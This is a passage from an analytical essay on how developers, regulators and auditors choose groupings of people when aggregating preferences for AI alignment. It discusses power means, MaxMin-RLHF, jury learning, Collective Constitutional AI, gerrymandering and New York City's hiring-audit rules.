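Putting all six people in one group also satisfies anonymity. For any p below 1, one group and no groups are the only two of the 203 possible partitions that do, and at p = −1 they produce opposite winners: X scores 4 with no groups and 6 with one group. Choosing between them requires a further reason, such as that the objective should reflect inequality between individuals. That is a good reason, but it is a view about fairness, and Wienand and colleagues, who want inequality due to circumstances at birth to count for more, have grounds to reject it.

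Baum also objects that "one individual, one vote" can let a majority tyrannise a minority. The framers of the US constitution gave every state two senators, whatever its population, to protect the small states. This objection has less force against a power mean with a low p. At p = −1, individual-level aggregation picks Y even though four of the six people do better under X. But developers who aggregate individuals still have to decide what counts as one individual's input. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it, so a vocal minority taught it to be vulgar.

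The second premise therefore holds only in a weak form. Some ways of grouping people are more arbitrary than others, and aggregating over individuals is among the least arbitrary, but no grouping is neutral between all reasonable views of fairness.

The step to the conclusion could still fail if the people drew the groups themselves, because the influence would then come from them. But they would need a rule for combining their opinions about the groups. Suppose the six people must choose between the packed pairs, which make Y win, and the cracked pairs {1,2}, {3,5} and {4,6}, which make X win. Persons 1 to 4 get 8 under X and 4.5 under Y, so they want the cracked pairs, while persons 5 and 6 want the packed ones. A majority vote goes four to two for the cracked pairs. If the developer instead applies the power mean at p = −1 to what each person would end up with, the packed pairs win by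 4.5 to 4. So a developer who chooses the rule still determines which groups are used. A majority vote on the groups would also undo the priority for the badly off that led the developer to set p at −1.

Baum describes this circularity in democracies as the question of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, designers can't leave decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation to the AI system, because those choices must be made before it can consult anybody. Designers have to impose some values to set up a fair procedure, yet the procedure still has to be legitimate. Mahendra Prasad, whom Baum cites, calls this the "democratic imposition problem."

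The regress affects every constitution, so it can't show that all partitions are illegitimate, but it does show that developers who consult people are still making ethical choices. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why consultation still matters. (Kevin Baum did not write the two papers above.) If developers knew for certain how a system should behave, they could justify its rules by showing that the rules were correct. Reasonable people disagree too deeply for that, so giving the affected people a say offers a political justification in place of a theoretical one. Steingrüber and Baum add that votes, lotteries for seats and deliberation can all be democratic if people run them properly, but that a procedure can also be democratic in name only. A consultation seems closer to being democratic in name only if everyone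 states their rewards but the developer alone then picks the partition that decides the winner.

### Intention, effect and procedure

The argument's conclusion still holds, but somebody must have the power it describes. Whether a particular use of that power is abusive might depend on what the person drawing the groups intended, how the groups affected the result, or how that person chose them. Three cases from the six-person example, all with population weights and p = −1, show where these criteria conflict.

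In the first case, the developer groups the six people by their departments, which existed long before the AI system and happen to be {1,2}, {3,5} and {4,6}. In the second, the developer sees from the rewards that persons 5 and 6 do badly under X, and pairs them so that the objective reflects this. In the third, the developer starts from the packed pairs but merges {3,4} with {5,6} because there are too few answers from persons 3 to 6 to estimate two separate averages. The group rewards under X become 8 and 5, and X scores 6 / (2/8 + 4/5) = 5.71.

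| Case | Intention | Winner | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| existing departments | none regarding the result | X | sound if the developer chose departments before seeing the rewards |
| badly off paired on purpose | to change the result | Y | sound if the developer announced the aim and had the authority to pursue it |
| groups merged for lack of data | none regarding the result | X | sound if the developer fixed the minimum sample beforehand |

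If we judge by intention, only the second case is suspect. That seems backwards, because it is the only case in which persons 5 and 6 avoid a reward of 2. We could condemn only bad intentions, but then the verdict would depend on whether protecting the badly off is a good aim, and people who prefer X may disagree. Intentions are also hard to prove, since a developer who used the departments because they already existed would build the same system as one who used them to make X win.

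The effect on the result is easier to observe, but it has to be measured against a baseline. Compared with individual-level aggregation, under which Y wins, the departments and the merger both changed the winner and the deliberate pairing did not. Compared with one group of six, under which X wins, only the deliberate pairing changed the winner. Anyone who applies this criterion must therefore choose a baseline first, which raises the second premise again.

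Procedure is the easiest to check, at least if the developer kept dated records. In discussing whether to build separate AI systems for separate groups, Conitzer and colleagues distinguish forming the groups before collecting feedback, for instance by country, from forming them afterwards based on that feedback. A developer who groups people beforehand knows less about which partition favours which policy. But the departments and the merger can both pass a procedural check even though persons 5 and 6 are left with a quarter of what the others get.

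Which criterion matters most depends partly on why people should have a say. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish instrumental reasons (giving people a say leads to better outcomes) from non-instrumental ones (it prevents some people from illegitimately ruling or coercing others). Someone persuaded by instrumental reasons will judge a partition mainly by its effect, while someone persuaded by non-instrumental reasons will judge it mainly by the procedure used to draw it.

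Baum proposes different grounds for calling a manipulation good or bad: whether the existing social choice process supports it, whether it improves standing, measurement or aggregation in that process, and whether it is good under an independent ethical theory. These grounds can also conflict. The merger improves measurement, because four people's answers give a steadier average than two, but it worsens aggregation by hiding the badly off. Deliberately pairing persons 5 and 6 looks good under an ethical theory that gives priority to the worst-off. It looks worse under partisan fairness, a principle Baum takes from work on voting districts. The principle is that aggregation should not systematically favour any particular set of values.

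It seems best to reserve "manipulation" for choosing a partition because of the winner it produces while giving those affected a different reason. That covers the developer who tries five criteria and reports one. It doesn't cover a developer who pairs persons 5 and 6 and says why, since anyone who objects knows what to object to. The honest merger isn't manipulative either, though it may still be unjust to persons 5 and 6. People harmed by a partition have a complaint whatever the developer's motives were.

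### Voting by order or by head

The French Estates-General of 1789 is a precedent for the department case, because its groups were centuries old rather than drawn for the occasion. Louis XVI summoned the assembly to deal with a financial crisis, and it opened at Versailles on 5 May. Its deputies represented three estates: 302 for the clergy, 289 for the nobility and 611 for the Third Estate, which was everyone else, about 98% of the population. The royal council had agreed in December 1788 to give the Third Estate as many deputies as the other two combined, but had not said how the assembly would count votes.

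The outcome depended on the voting method. In a vote by order, each estate would settle its position internally and then cast one vote, so the clergy and nobility could defeat the Third Estate by two to one. In a vote by head, each deputy would have one vote, and the Third Estate's 611 deputies would slightly outnumber the other estates' 591. Voting by order resembles giving groups equal weight. Voting by head is closer to weighting them by population, though only among deputies, because the estates still determined how many deputies each part of the population had.

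The clergy and the nobility also gained from being counted as two groups. They shared an interest in their privileges and held two of the three votes, whereas a single privileged order would have held one of two. Conitzer and colleagues mention false-name-proofness, the requirement that nobody gains by taking part through several accounts. A rule that gives each group one vote fails the corresponding requirement for groups.

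Voting by order also hid disagreement inside each estate. On 6 May the nobles voted by 188 to 46 against checking credentials jointly with the Third Estate. Under voting by order, those 46 dissenters had no influence outside their own chamber. If votes had been counted by head, they could have added to the Third Estate's majority. Even an average of the nobles' votes would have partly reflected their dissent.

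The assembly could not settle the dispute by a vote, because it would first have had to decide whether to hold that vote by order or by head. If all the deputies had followed the interest of their estate, a vote by order would have chosen voting by order, and a vote by head would have chosen voting by head. On 17 June the deputies of the Third Estate voted by 491 to 89 to call themselves the National Assembly. They ended the regress by claiming the authority to settle the question themselves. Being old did not make the estates neutral, and the same is true of departments that predate an AI system. The departments' age shows only that nobody drew them to win this particular dispute, and somebody still chose to use them.

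### Electoral districts

The comparison with voting districts is closer in one way, because people do draw districts to win. Suppose nine voters, five for party A and four for party B, live in three districts of three. If the districts are AAA, ABB and ABB, party B wins two of the three seats with fewer votes than party A. The mapmaker has packed three A voters into one district, where two would have been enough to win, and cracked the other two, splitting them between districts where each is outvoted. With the districts AAB, AAB and ABB, party A wins two seats. Baum connects gerrymandering with the more general modifiable areal unit problem in geography, in which figures calculated for areas change when the boundaries do, even if nobody drew the boundaries to gain an advantage.

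The analogy with gerrymandering fails because districts and power means treat the members of a group differently. A district elects one winner, so winning three to nothing has the same effect as winning two to one, and the extra vote is wasted. A power mean uses each group's average, which changes whenever any member's reward changes. Packing usually hurts the voters who are packed together, because it wastes their votes. In a power mean with a low p, it helps badly-off people, because their group's average stays low and gets extra weight. Cracking can hurt in both settings. Packing may therefore count in a developer's favour, even though it would be a serious charge against someone drawing electoral districts.

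The limits on manipulation also differ. A party that wins bare majorities in a bare majority of districts can control a legislature with little more than a quarter of the vote, if the districts are large and numerous enough. With population weights, a partition can move a policy's score only within the bounds given earlier. But the developer trains only one policy in the end, so when two policies have close scores, a small change in a group average can decide which one it is, as a few voters can decide a marginal district. Reward groups also have no map on which a strange shape could make people suspicious, and a strange list of annotators looks like any other list.

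### Why people's input counts

How much a doubtful grouping matters also depends on why the developer collected people's judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence, and exercising authority as representatives of the wider population.

If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgment, the designers may overrule them, and the best grouping is whichever one reproduces what the designers would have said. The paper's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When selecting annotators, the researchers counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Annotators in this role have no grounds to complain about how they are grouped, since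 nobody promised them a say, but people affected by the system may well have grounds.

If annotators supply evidence, a grouping is legitimate to the extent that it improves that evidence, which depends on what the evidence is about. For a factual question such as a drug dose, a developer might reasonably group annotators who influence one another, to avoid treating their answers as independent. For a community's standards of offensiveness, the paper recommends a representative pool and a measure that preserves the spread of opinion. In that case, merging {3,4} with {5,6} looks dubious even when data is scarce, because the merged group would average 5 when each of its members has either 8 or 2.

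The authority model is the most demanding of the three. It treats annotators like a small legislature, whose input binds the developer because of who they are, whether or not they are right. The paper bases that authority on random or representative selection and on the developer's consent to be bound. Groups then distribute power, and the paper allows that a minority may deserve more influence than its numbers would give it. But a developer who redraws the groups after seeing the votes takes back the authority it claimed to delegate. Noisy averages are a good reason to merge groups when estimating what people think, but they don't justify merging groups that hold power, just as a low survey response wouldn't justify merging two constituencies.

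The paper classes "jury learning", a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues, under authority. This is an awkward fit because the practitioner decides which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions, which is the same power that a partition gives. The jurors' authority is therefore only as independent as the practitioner who chooses them.

The worst case is a developer who claims to use one model but runs another. The paper calls this misattribution and compares it to "agency laundering", in which designers advertise a process driven by experts or the public but keep control themselves, while appearing to pass on some of the responsibility for harm. Baum compares it to authoritarian governments that hold sham elections to look legitimate. Dividing stakeholders into groups suits this purpose well, because the developer can consult a perfectly representative sample, report every answer truthfully,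 and still determine the outcome by choosing whose answers to average together.

The paper recommends using the designers' own judgment for matters of tone, evidence for facts and community standards, and authority for political controversies on which reasonable people disagree. A single system may therefore need different groupings for different questions. Grouping people by department might be good enough for deciding how formal an office assistant should sound, since averaging person 3 with person 5 does little harm there. The same grouping would need a much better justification if the assistant also decided whose requests to handle first.

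## Developers and the algorithms they choose

Developers usually draw the groups themselves, in one of three ways. They can name categories, such as countries or age bands, and sort people into them. They can compose a panel with a set number of seats for each kind of person. Or they can run a clustering algorithm, which groups people by their answers. With clustering, nobody writes down a list of groups, but the developer still decides what the algorithm compares, how it measures similarity and how many groups it returns. In the six-person example, these settings are enough to change the winner.

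### Named categories

Developers who name categories often take them from a survey. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used Pew opinion polls, which record each respondent's background, to train language models to give the answers that particular groups of Americans favour. They sorted the respondents separately by political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status, which gave 13 groups.

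Each group had to be large enough to have a stable most popular answer, so Zhao and colleagues merged some categories and dropped people who fitted none. They combined divorced, separated and widowed respondents into one group. They placed independents who lean towards a party with that party's supporters, and left respondents with no lean out of the political groups. Merging categories changes how respondents are divided, and dropping people reduces the number whose answers count. Pew had already made part of this choice when it wrote its questionnaire, which offered only two genders, so the study has no group for anyone else.

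Each model then learns to prefer its group's most popular answer to all the others. If 40% of a group choose one answer, 35% another and 25% a third, the model learns the first answer, and the other 60% of the group have no influence on it. A group average would at least reflect the views of that 60%.

### Panels

A developer who assembles a panel decides more than its demographic mix. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* lists the number of annotators, their qualifications, whether to select them at random, and whether to remove people who give too many unexpected answers. Removing those people could exclude the annotators whose views differ from the developer's.

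In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a tool for composing panels of simulated jurors. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 annotators, to predict how any of those annotators would rate a new comment. A developer describes who should fill each of twelve seats, such as "Black woman" or "conservative". The software draws 100 juries that match those descriptions, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

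Seats act as weights, so giving a group four seats instead of two doubles its influence. Developers can also vary the seats by topic, for instance by adding women when a comment concerns women's rights. Another feature finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Gordon and colleagues offer this as a way to see how much a decision depends on who is on the jury, but someone could just as easily use it to find a jury that would give the verdict they wanted.

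Their tests also show that demographic categories leave out much of what distinguishes one annotator from another. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a standard model with no information about the annotators mispredicted individual ratings by 0.90 on average. Adding the annotators' demographics reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, so grouping annotators by these categories would average together people who rate comments quite differently.

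### Why clustering is still a choice

K-means is a common clustering algorithm. The developer describes each person by a list of numbers, called features, and picks the number of groups, K. The algorithm starts with K centres, often at random positions. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group's features, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

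Suppose a developer runs k-means on the six people, using their rewards under policies X and Z as features. Persons 1 and 2 have rewards of 8 and 2, persons 3 and 4 have 8 and 8, and persons 5 and 6 have 2 and 8. Policy Y gives everyone 4.5, so including it would not help separate them. With K = 3, the algorithm finds the three pairs. With K = 2, it has to merge persons 3 and 4 with one of the other pairs. Both mergers fit the data equally well, so the result depends on where the cluster centers start.

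The developer can also determine the groups by choosing different features. Given only rewards under X, the algorithm separates persons 5 and 6 from everybody else, and given only rewards under Z, it separates persons 1 and 2. The scores below use p = −1 and population weights.

| Developer's settings | Groups | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3, rewards under X and Z | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | Y |
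| K = 2, rewards under X only | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6} | 4 | 4.5 | 5.71 | Z |
| K = 2, rewards under Z only | {1,2}, {3,4,5,6} | 5.71 | 4.5 | 4 | X |

Maximin picks the same three winners. The measure of distance matters too. If the developer uses both features but counts differences under Z twice, the algorithm with K = 2 separates persons 1 and 2, and X wins.

With two groups (K = 2), grouping people only by their rewards under one policy makes that policy lose. The algorithm puts the people whom that policy serves badly together in one group, and averages the people whom the other policy serves badly with better-off ones. In a real system, the features used for grouping come from the prompts that annotators judged. A developer who asks mostly about tone will find groups that differ in the tone they prefer, and may average together people who disagree about politics.

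Clustering has an advantage over existing categories such as departments. It groups similar people together (packing), and with enough groups the score approaches that of individual-level aggregation. In the table, this happens at K = 3.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, combined clustering with maximin. The method works as follows.

1. The developer supplies people's comparisons between responses, labelled by person, together with the number of clusters and a starting reward model for each cluster.
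2. For each person and each cluster, the algorithm takes the probability that the cluster's reward model gives to each of the person's choices and multiplies these probabilities. The person joins the cluster with the highest product.
3. The algorithm refits each cluster's reward model to the choices of its current members.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until they settle. This loop is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to estimate groups and their properties together.
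5. Policy training then begins. At each step, the algorithm estimates how much reward each cluster gets from the current policy, finds the cluster with the least, and updates the policy to raise that cluster's reward. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy near the starting model.

Suppose a person has made three choices. One cluster's reward model assigns those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, whose product is 0.336. Another cluster's model assigns them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, whose product is 0.27. The person joins the first cluster because its product is higher, but may move later because the reward models change in every round.

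Chakraborty and colleagues base the objective on an egalitarian rule, which they state as maximising the minimum utility of all *individuals*, but their objective takes the minimum over clusters. If the clusters were {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}, the worst-off cluster under X would have a reward of 5, although persons 5 and 6 have 2. The egalitarian argument supports the method only insofar as people in the same cluster do about equally well. People's choices also can't show which cluster is worst off, because they reveal only differences between rewards.

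In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews for an invented population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate 60 annotators, half with one set of tastes and half with another. The researchers set the algorithm to find two clusters, and after four rounds it had sorted all 60 correctly. On one dataset, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one set of tastes and 60% judged by the other. A policy trained on a single pooled reward model won 56% and 52%. When the first kind of annotator outnumbered the second ten to one, the pooled policy won only 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's tastes.

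These results are good for a population made up of two kinds of people, when the developer knows there are two. They don't show how the method performs if real annotators differ by degree, or if the developer chooses the wrong number of clusters.

### How many clusters

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* includes a method that clusters people and trains a separate policy for each cluster. The paper proves a bound on how far these policies fall short of what people want. One part of the bound grows with the number of clusters, because each cluster's reward model learns from fewer people's data. Another part measures how much people differ from the rest of their cluster, and more clusters can reduce it. A developer with more comparisons per person can therefore justify more clusters.

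This is a sensible way to choose K for predicting preferences, but it makes the partition depend on the annotation budget. In the six-person example, collecting more data could lead a developer to choose K = 3 instead of K = 2, which would change the winner.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. When the minority supplied less than about 20% of the data, MaxMin-RLHF served that group much worse than a policy trained on the group's true rewards. The objective still favoured the worst-off group, but the algorithm had too little data to learn what that group wanted.

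Packing therefore protects people only if the developer can estimate their rewards. Suppose persons 5 and 6 have their own group, but its reward model overestimates their average under X as 5 instead of 2. If all other estimates are correct, X beats Y by 6.67 to 4.5. Mukherjee and colleagues reduce such errors with a model layer that learns shared traits from everyone's data, plus a small set of weights for each group. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. Their method assumes the developer already knows who belongs to which group, though they note that clustering could supply the groups.

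Developers who use the clustering algorithm in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* must still choose the number of clusters, K. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) say that the algorithm finds the best number, but it takes K as an input. Their test divides 21 annotators of text summaries into two groups. The two groups' reward models identified the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model and 50% for guessing. These small gains are weak evidence that the annotators form two groups.

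Their experiment also illustrates how features affect similarity. They described each annotator by a list of numbers that the model learned during training. With eight numbers per annotator, the most similar pair they report was annotators 8 and 9, and with sixteen it was annotators 3 and 5. Some of this difference may be chance variation between training runs, but that variation also affects the groups a developer gets by clustering on such lists.

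Even an algorithm that did select K, the number of clusters, would need a criterion for comparing different values, and the developer would have to choose that criterion. Some newer methods avoid clusters. Liu and colleagues describe one that uses a low-rank matrix to predict people's rewards from information about them, which in effect assumes that a few underlying traits explain the differences. The developer still has to decide how many traits to allow.

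### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used clustering to turn public opinion into training rules. They built on Constitutional AI, which trains a model to prefer responses that fit a list of written principles.

The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Their survey company's tools didn't let them balance the sample by race, and they screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including seven based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

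Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that this kind of training can't carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Removing statements can also affect the groups, because Polis compares people by their votes on statements.

The researchers found the groups using the platform's standard method. It treats each participant's votes as a row of numbers and uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the rows differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map, which k-means divides into groups, in this case two. Participants who disagreed about something unrelated to those two directions could still land close together. The votes also covered at most 14% of the possible participant-statement pairs, so the map depended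 on how the many missing votes were handled.

The researchers then ranked statements by group-aware consensus. For each group, they estimated the probability that a random member would agree with the statement, then multiplied these probabilities. With a fixed number of groups, this gives the same ranking as the equally weighted geometric mean, the power mean at p = 0. The median score was 0.70.

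To set the cutoff, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-ranked statements until those also contained 95 ideas, which meant accepting scores as low as 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model. They list the aggregation method, the merging and the rewording among the choices that could make the principles less representative of the public.

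They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other in mathematics and language understanding.

The product is meant to protect minorities, because a low rate in any group pulls the whole score down, but it protects only the minorities that the clustering puts in their own group. Suppose 10% of participants reject a statement that everybody else accepts. If the dissenters form their own group, the score is 0, but if they are spread evenly over two groups, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the cutoff.

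Splitting a group can also change which of two statements ranks higher. Suppose statement s has agreement rates of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, while statement t has rates of 0.7 in A and 0.75 in B.

| Groups | Score of s | Score of t | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 | s |
| A and two identical halves of B | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 | 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.394 | t |
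| two identical halves of A, and B | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.75 ≈ 0.368 | s |

Splitting B changes no one's vote, but it makes B's rates count twice, and B prefers t. Splitting a group usually has this effect when groups are weighted equally, and weighting them by population would remove it.

It is uncertain how much the two groups mattered in the actual experiment. Participants agreed about most statements, so grouping them could hide less disagreement. But the cutoff of 0.723 was close to the median, so modest changes in the scores could have moved statements into or out of the constitution. Anyone could test this with the released votes and code.

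### Effects on behaviour

Several experiments show that a developer's choice of people can change what a trained system does. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the original annotators. On average, a jury's verdict differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Annotators had disagreed more about these comments than about the rest.

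The figure probably overstates the effect of the jury. The standard classifier was a different and less accurate model, so some verdicts may have changed because the predictions improved. A cleaner comparison would have used the same model with a jury that matched the original annotators.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closer to isolating whose feedback mattered. They collected 27,375 ratings of responses to prompts about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, repeated this with seven base models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

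Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' feedback was 4.7 points. Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Other design choices often mattered more. The table uses figures from the paper's detailed results, which differ slightly and express 5 points as 0.05.

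| Design choice | Comparison | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose feedback | liberal or conservative | emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Whose feedback | White or Black | emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Whose feedback | female or male | toxicity | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | five points or two | toxicity | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | keep all ratings or take the majority | toxicity | 0.084 |
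| Disagreement | keep all ratings or only unanimous ones | toxicity | 0.203 |
| Training algorithm | DPO or GRPO | toxicity | 0.139 |

DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, while GRPO samples several responses and reinforces those with higher rewards. The rating scale had about the same effect as the choice of group, and the other choices had larger effects. The result for unanimous ratings may partly reflect a smaller training set, because raters disagreed in about 85% of cases.

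Agreement was low within the groups as well. Ali and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on "conservative feedback" thus learned from people who often disagreed, and an average for that group would hide much of the disagreement.

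Zhao and colleagues found effects beyond the opinions they had trained on. They showed their models posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict, and measured how strongly the replies affirmed the author. Training on Republicans' answers made the replies less affirming in all four base models, while training on Democrats' answers made them more affirming in three. They trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

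### The same people in different groups

Gordon, Ali, Zhao and their colleagues all varied whose feedback the system used. This changes who is counted or how much each person counts, which could change the result even if the system aggregated individual ratings without grouping people. None of the studies described here keeps the people, their ratings and the formula fixed while moving people between groups.

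The nearest thing to a direct test of how a partition affects a trained model is the comparison between MaxMin-RLHF and ordinary RLHF when both kinds of simulated annotator are equally common. With a single cluster, MaxMin-RLHF reduces to ordinary RLHF, so this is roughly a comparison between one group and two. Using two groups raised the win rate, as judged by one set of tastes, from 52% to 60% on one dataset, and produced gains of two to three points on the other two. This suggests that the partition can matter, but the comparison used only 50 test prompts and did not include other ways of dividing the annotators into two groups.

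Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing respondents at random as a control, to separate the effect of a demographic label from other properties of a group's answers, such as how much its members disagree. Random groups would also help test objectives built on group averages. If the groups are large, each policy's average reward is nearly the same in every group, so with population weights its score is close to its plain average, whatever the value of p.

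A developer could train policies on the same ratings with random groups, with clusters and with no groups, repeating each several times to allow for chance. Random groups would put the objective near its upper bound, and aggregating individual ratings without groups would put it at its lower bound. If the policies trained at these two extremes behaved alike, the choice of groups would probably matter little for that system.

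## Regulators and auditors

People outside the company that builds an AI system can also decide which groups matter. New York City's law on hiring software lists the groups, while the EU's AI Act requires the organisation using a system to name them. Auditors can also choose their own groups to test. Almost all of these rules concern how a system is assessed, and they seldom mention its training objective. But developers have a reason to train a system to do well on its tests, so a category that starts in an audit can end up in the objective.

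### New York City's list

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021, according to *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. The law forbids employers to use software that makes or substantially assists hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the test. The auditor compares categories of applicants separately by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. In each comparison, the auditor calculates every category's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most selected category gives the category's impact ratio. If the software gives scores, the auditor instead uses the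 share of each category that scores above the median.

The rules therefore require dividing the same applicants in three ways, and the division that combines the other two is the strictest. A category's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. Dividing categories further can lower the lowest impact ratio but never raise it. The rules' two worked examples show how large the difference can be.

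| Example | Applicants | Lowest ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race or ethnicity | Lowest ratio by combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| résumé screening | 2,571 | 0.979 | 0.84 | 0.789 |
| "culture fit" score | 168 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The rules set no minimum ratio, but they cite federal guidelines under which a ratio below four fifths generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. In the first example, the only ratio below four fifths is for Native American and Alaska Native women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants. If the auditor leaves them out, the lowest ratio is 0.806, for Black men.

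There is a reasonable case for leaving out so small a group, because the software selected 7 of the 17 women and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But a minimum number of people would deal with chance variation better than a minimum share of the data does. In the second example, the four Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men are 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to report a ratio for them. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,999.

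Even when a group is excluded, the employer must still publish its size and selection rate, from which anyone can work out the missing ratio. For people whose sex or race is unknown, the auditor reports only how many there are, which is 250 in the first example.

Auditors can also combine data from several employers that use the same software. Suppose the software selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one firm, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5 at each firm, but 1.00 in the combined data. The rules specify the categories in detail, yet allow this averaging across workplaces.

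### Borrowed categories

The city's rules take their categories from the EEO-1, a federal form. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to use the form to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers every year (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which collects the forms, proposed to end this duty. It argued that the data was "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws", that the burden outweighed the benefits, and that the requirement might promote discrimination. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to end it. The commission has no role in Local Law 144, and its vote does not repeal that law. But the city's rules refer to the reporting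 duty that the commission has decided to abolish, so the law's partition is now unsettled. The city could treat the old list as frozen or write its own.

Something similar has happened to the government's general standard for data on race and ethnicity, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The directive is meant to make data comparable across federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised it in March 2024. The previous version, from 1997, asked about Hispanic origin separately from race and counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. The revision combined the two questions and gave Middle Eastern or North African people their own category. According to OMB (2024), a working group began a review in 2022 and published proposals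 for public comment in January 2023, and OMB then made the final decision.

A new category can change the results for people who don't belong to it. In the city's first example, the software selected 412 of 797 White applicants, the highest rate of any race or ethnicity. Suppose 97 of them were of Middle Eastern or North African origin, and the software selected 20 of that group. If they had a separate category, its rate would be 21%, and the rate for the remaining White applicants would rise from 52% to 56%. Because each category's rate is divided by the highest rate, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.78, although the software's selections would be the same.

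It is also uncertain who would belong to the new category. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) gives estimates for 2024 from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on how one counts ancestry, race and language. An objective that weights groups by population would give this one about two thirds more weight under the widest definition than under the narrowest. Even the highest estimate is about 1.5% of the country's population, so if the city adopted the category and a firm's applicants mirrored the country, an auditor could leave the group out of the ratios.

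In September 2025 OMB (2025) announced that the revision's provisions "continue to be in effect", but extended the deadlines. Federal data collections now have until 28 September 2029 to comply (DCI Consulting, *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*). That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials might not use the new categories at all. In March 2026 OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans.

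The Census Bureau went further in May 2026, when it reversed course and kept the 1997 categories for the American Community Survey, its large annual survey, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports. In September, officials proposed that the census stop asking about race and leave out millions of residents, according to *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026). That proposal would change who is counted as well as how they are grouped.

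### Groups named by the user of the system

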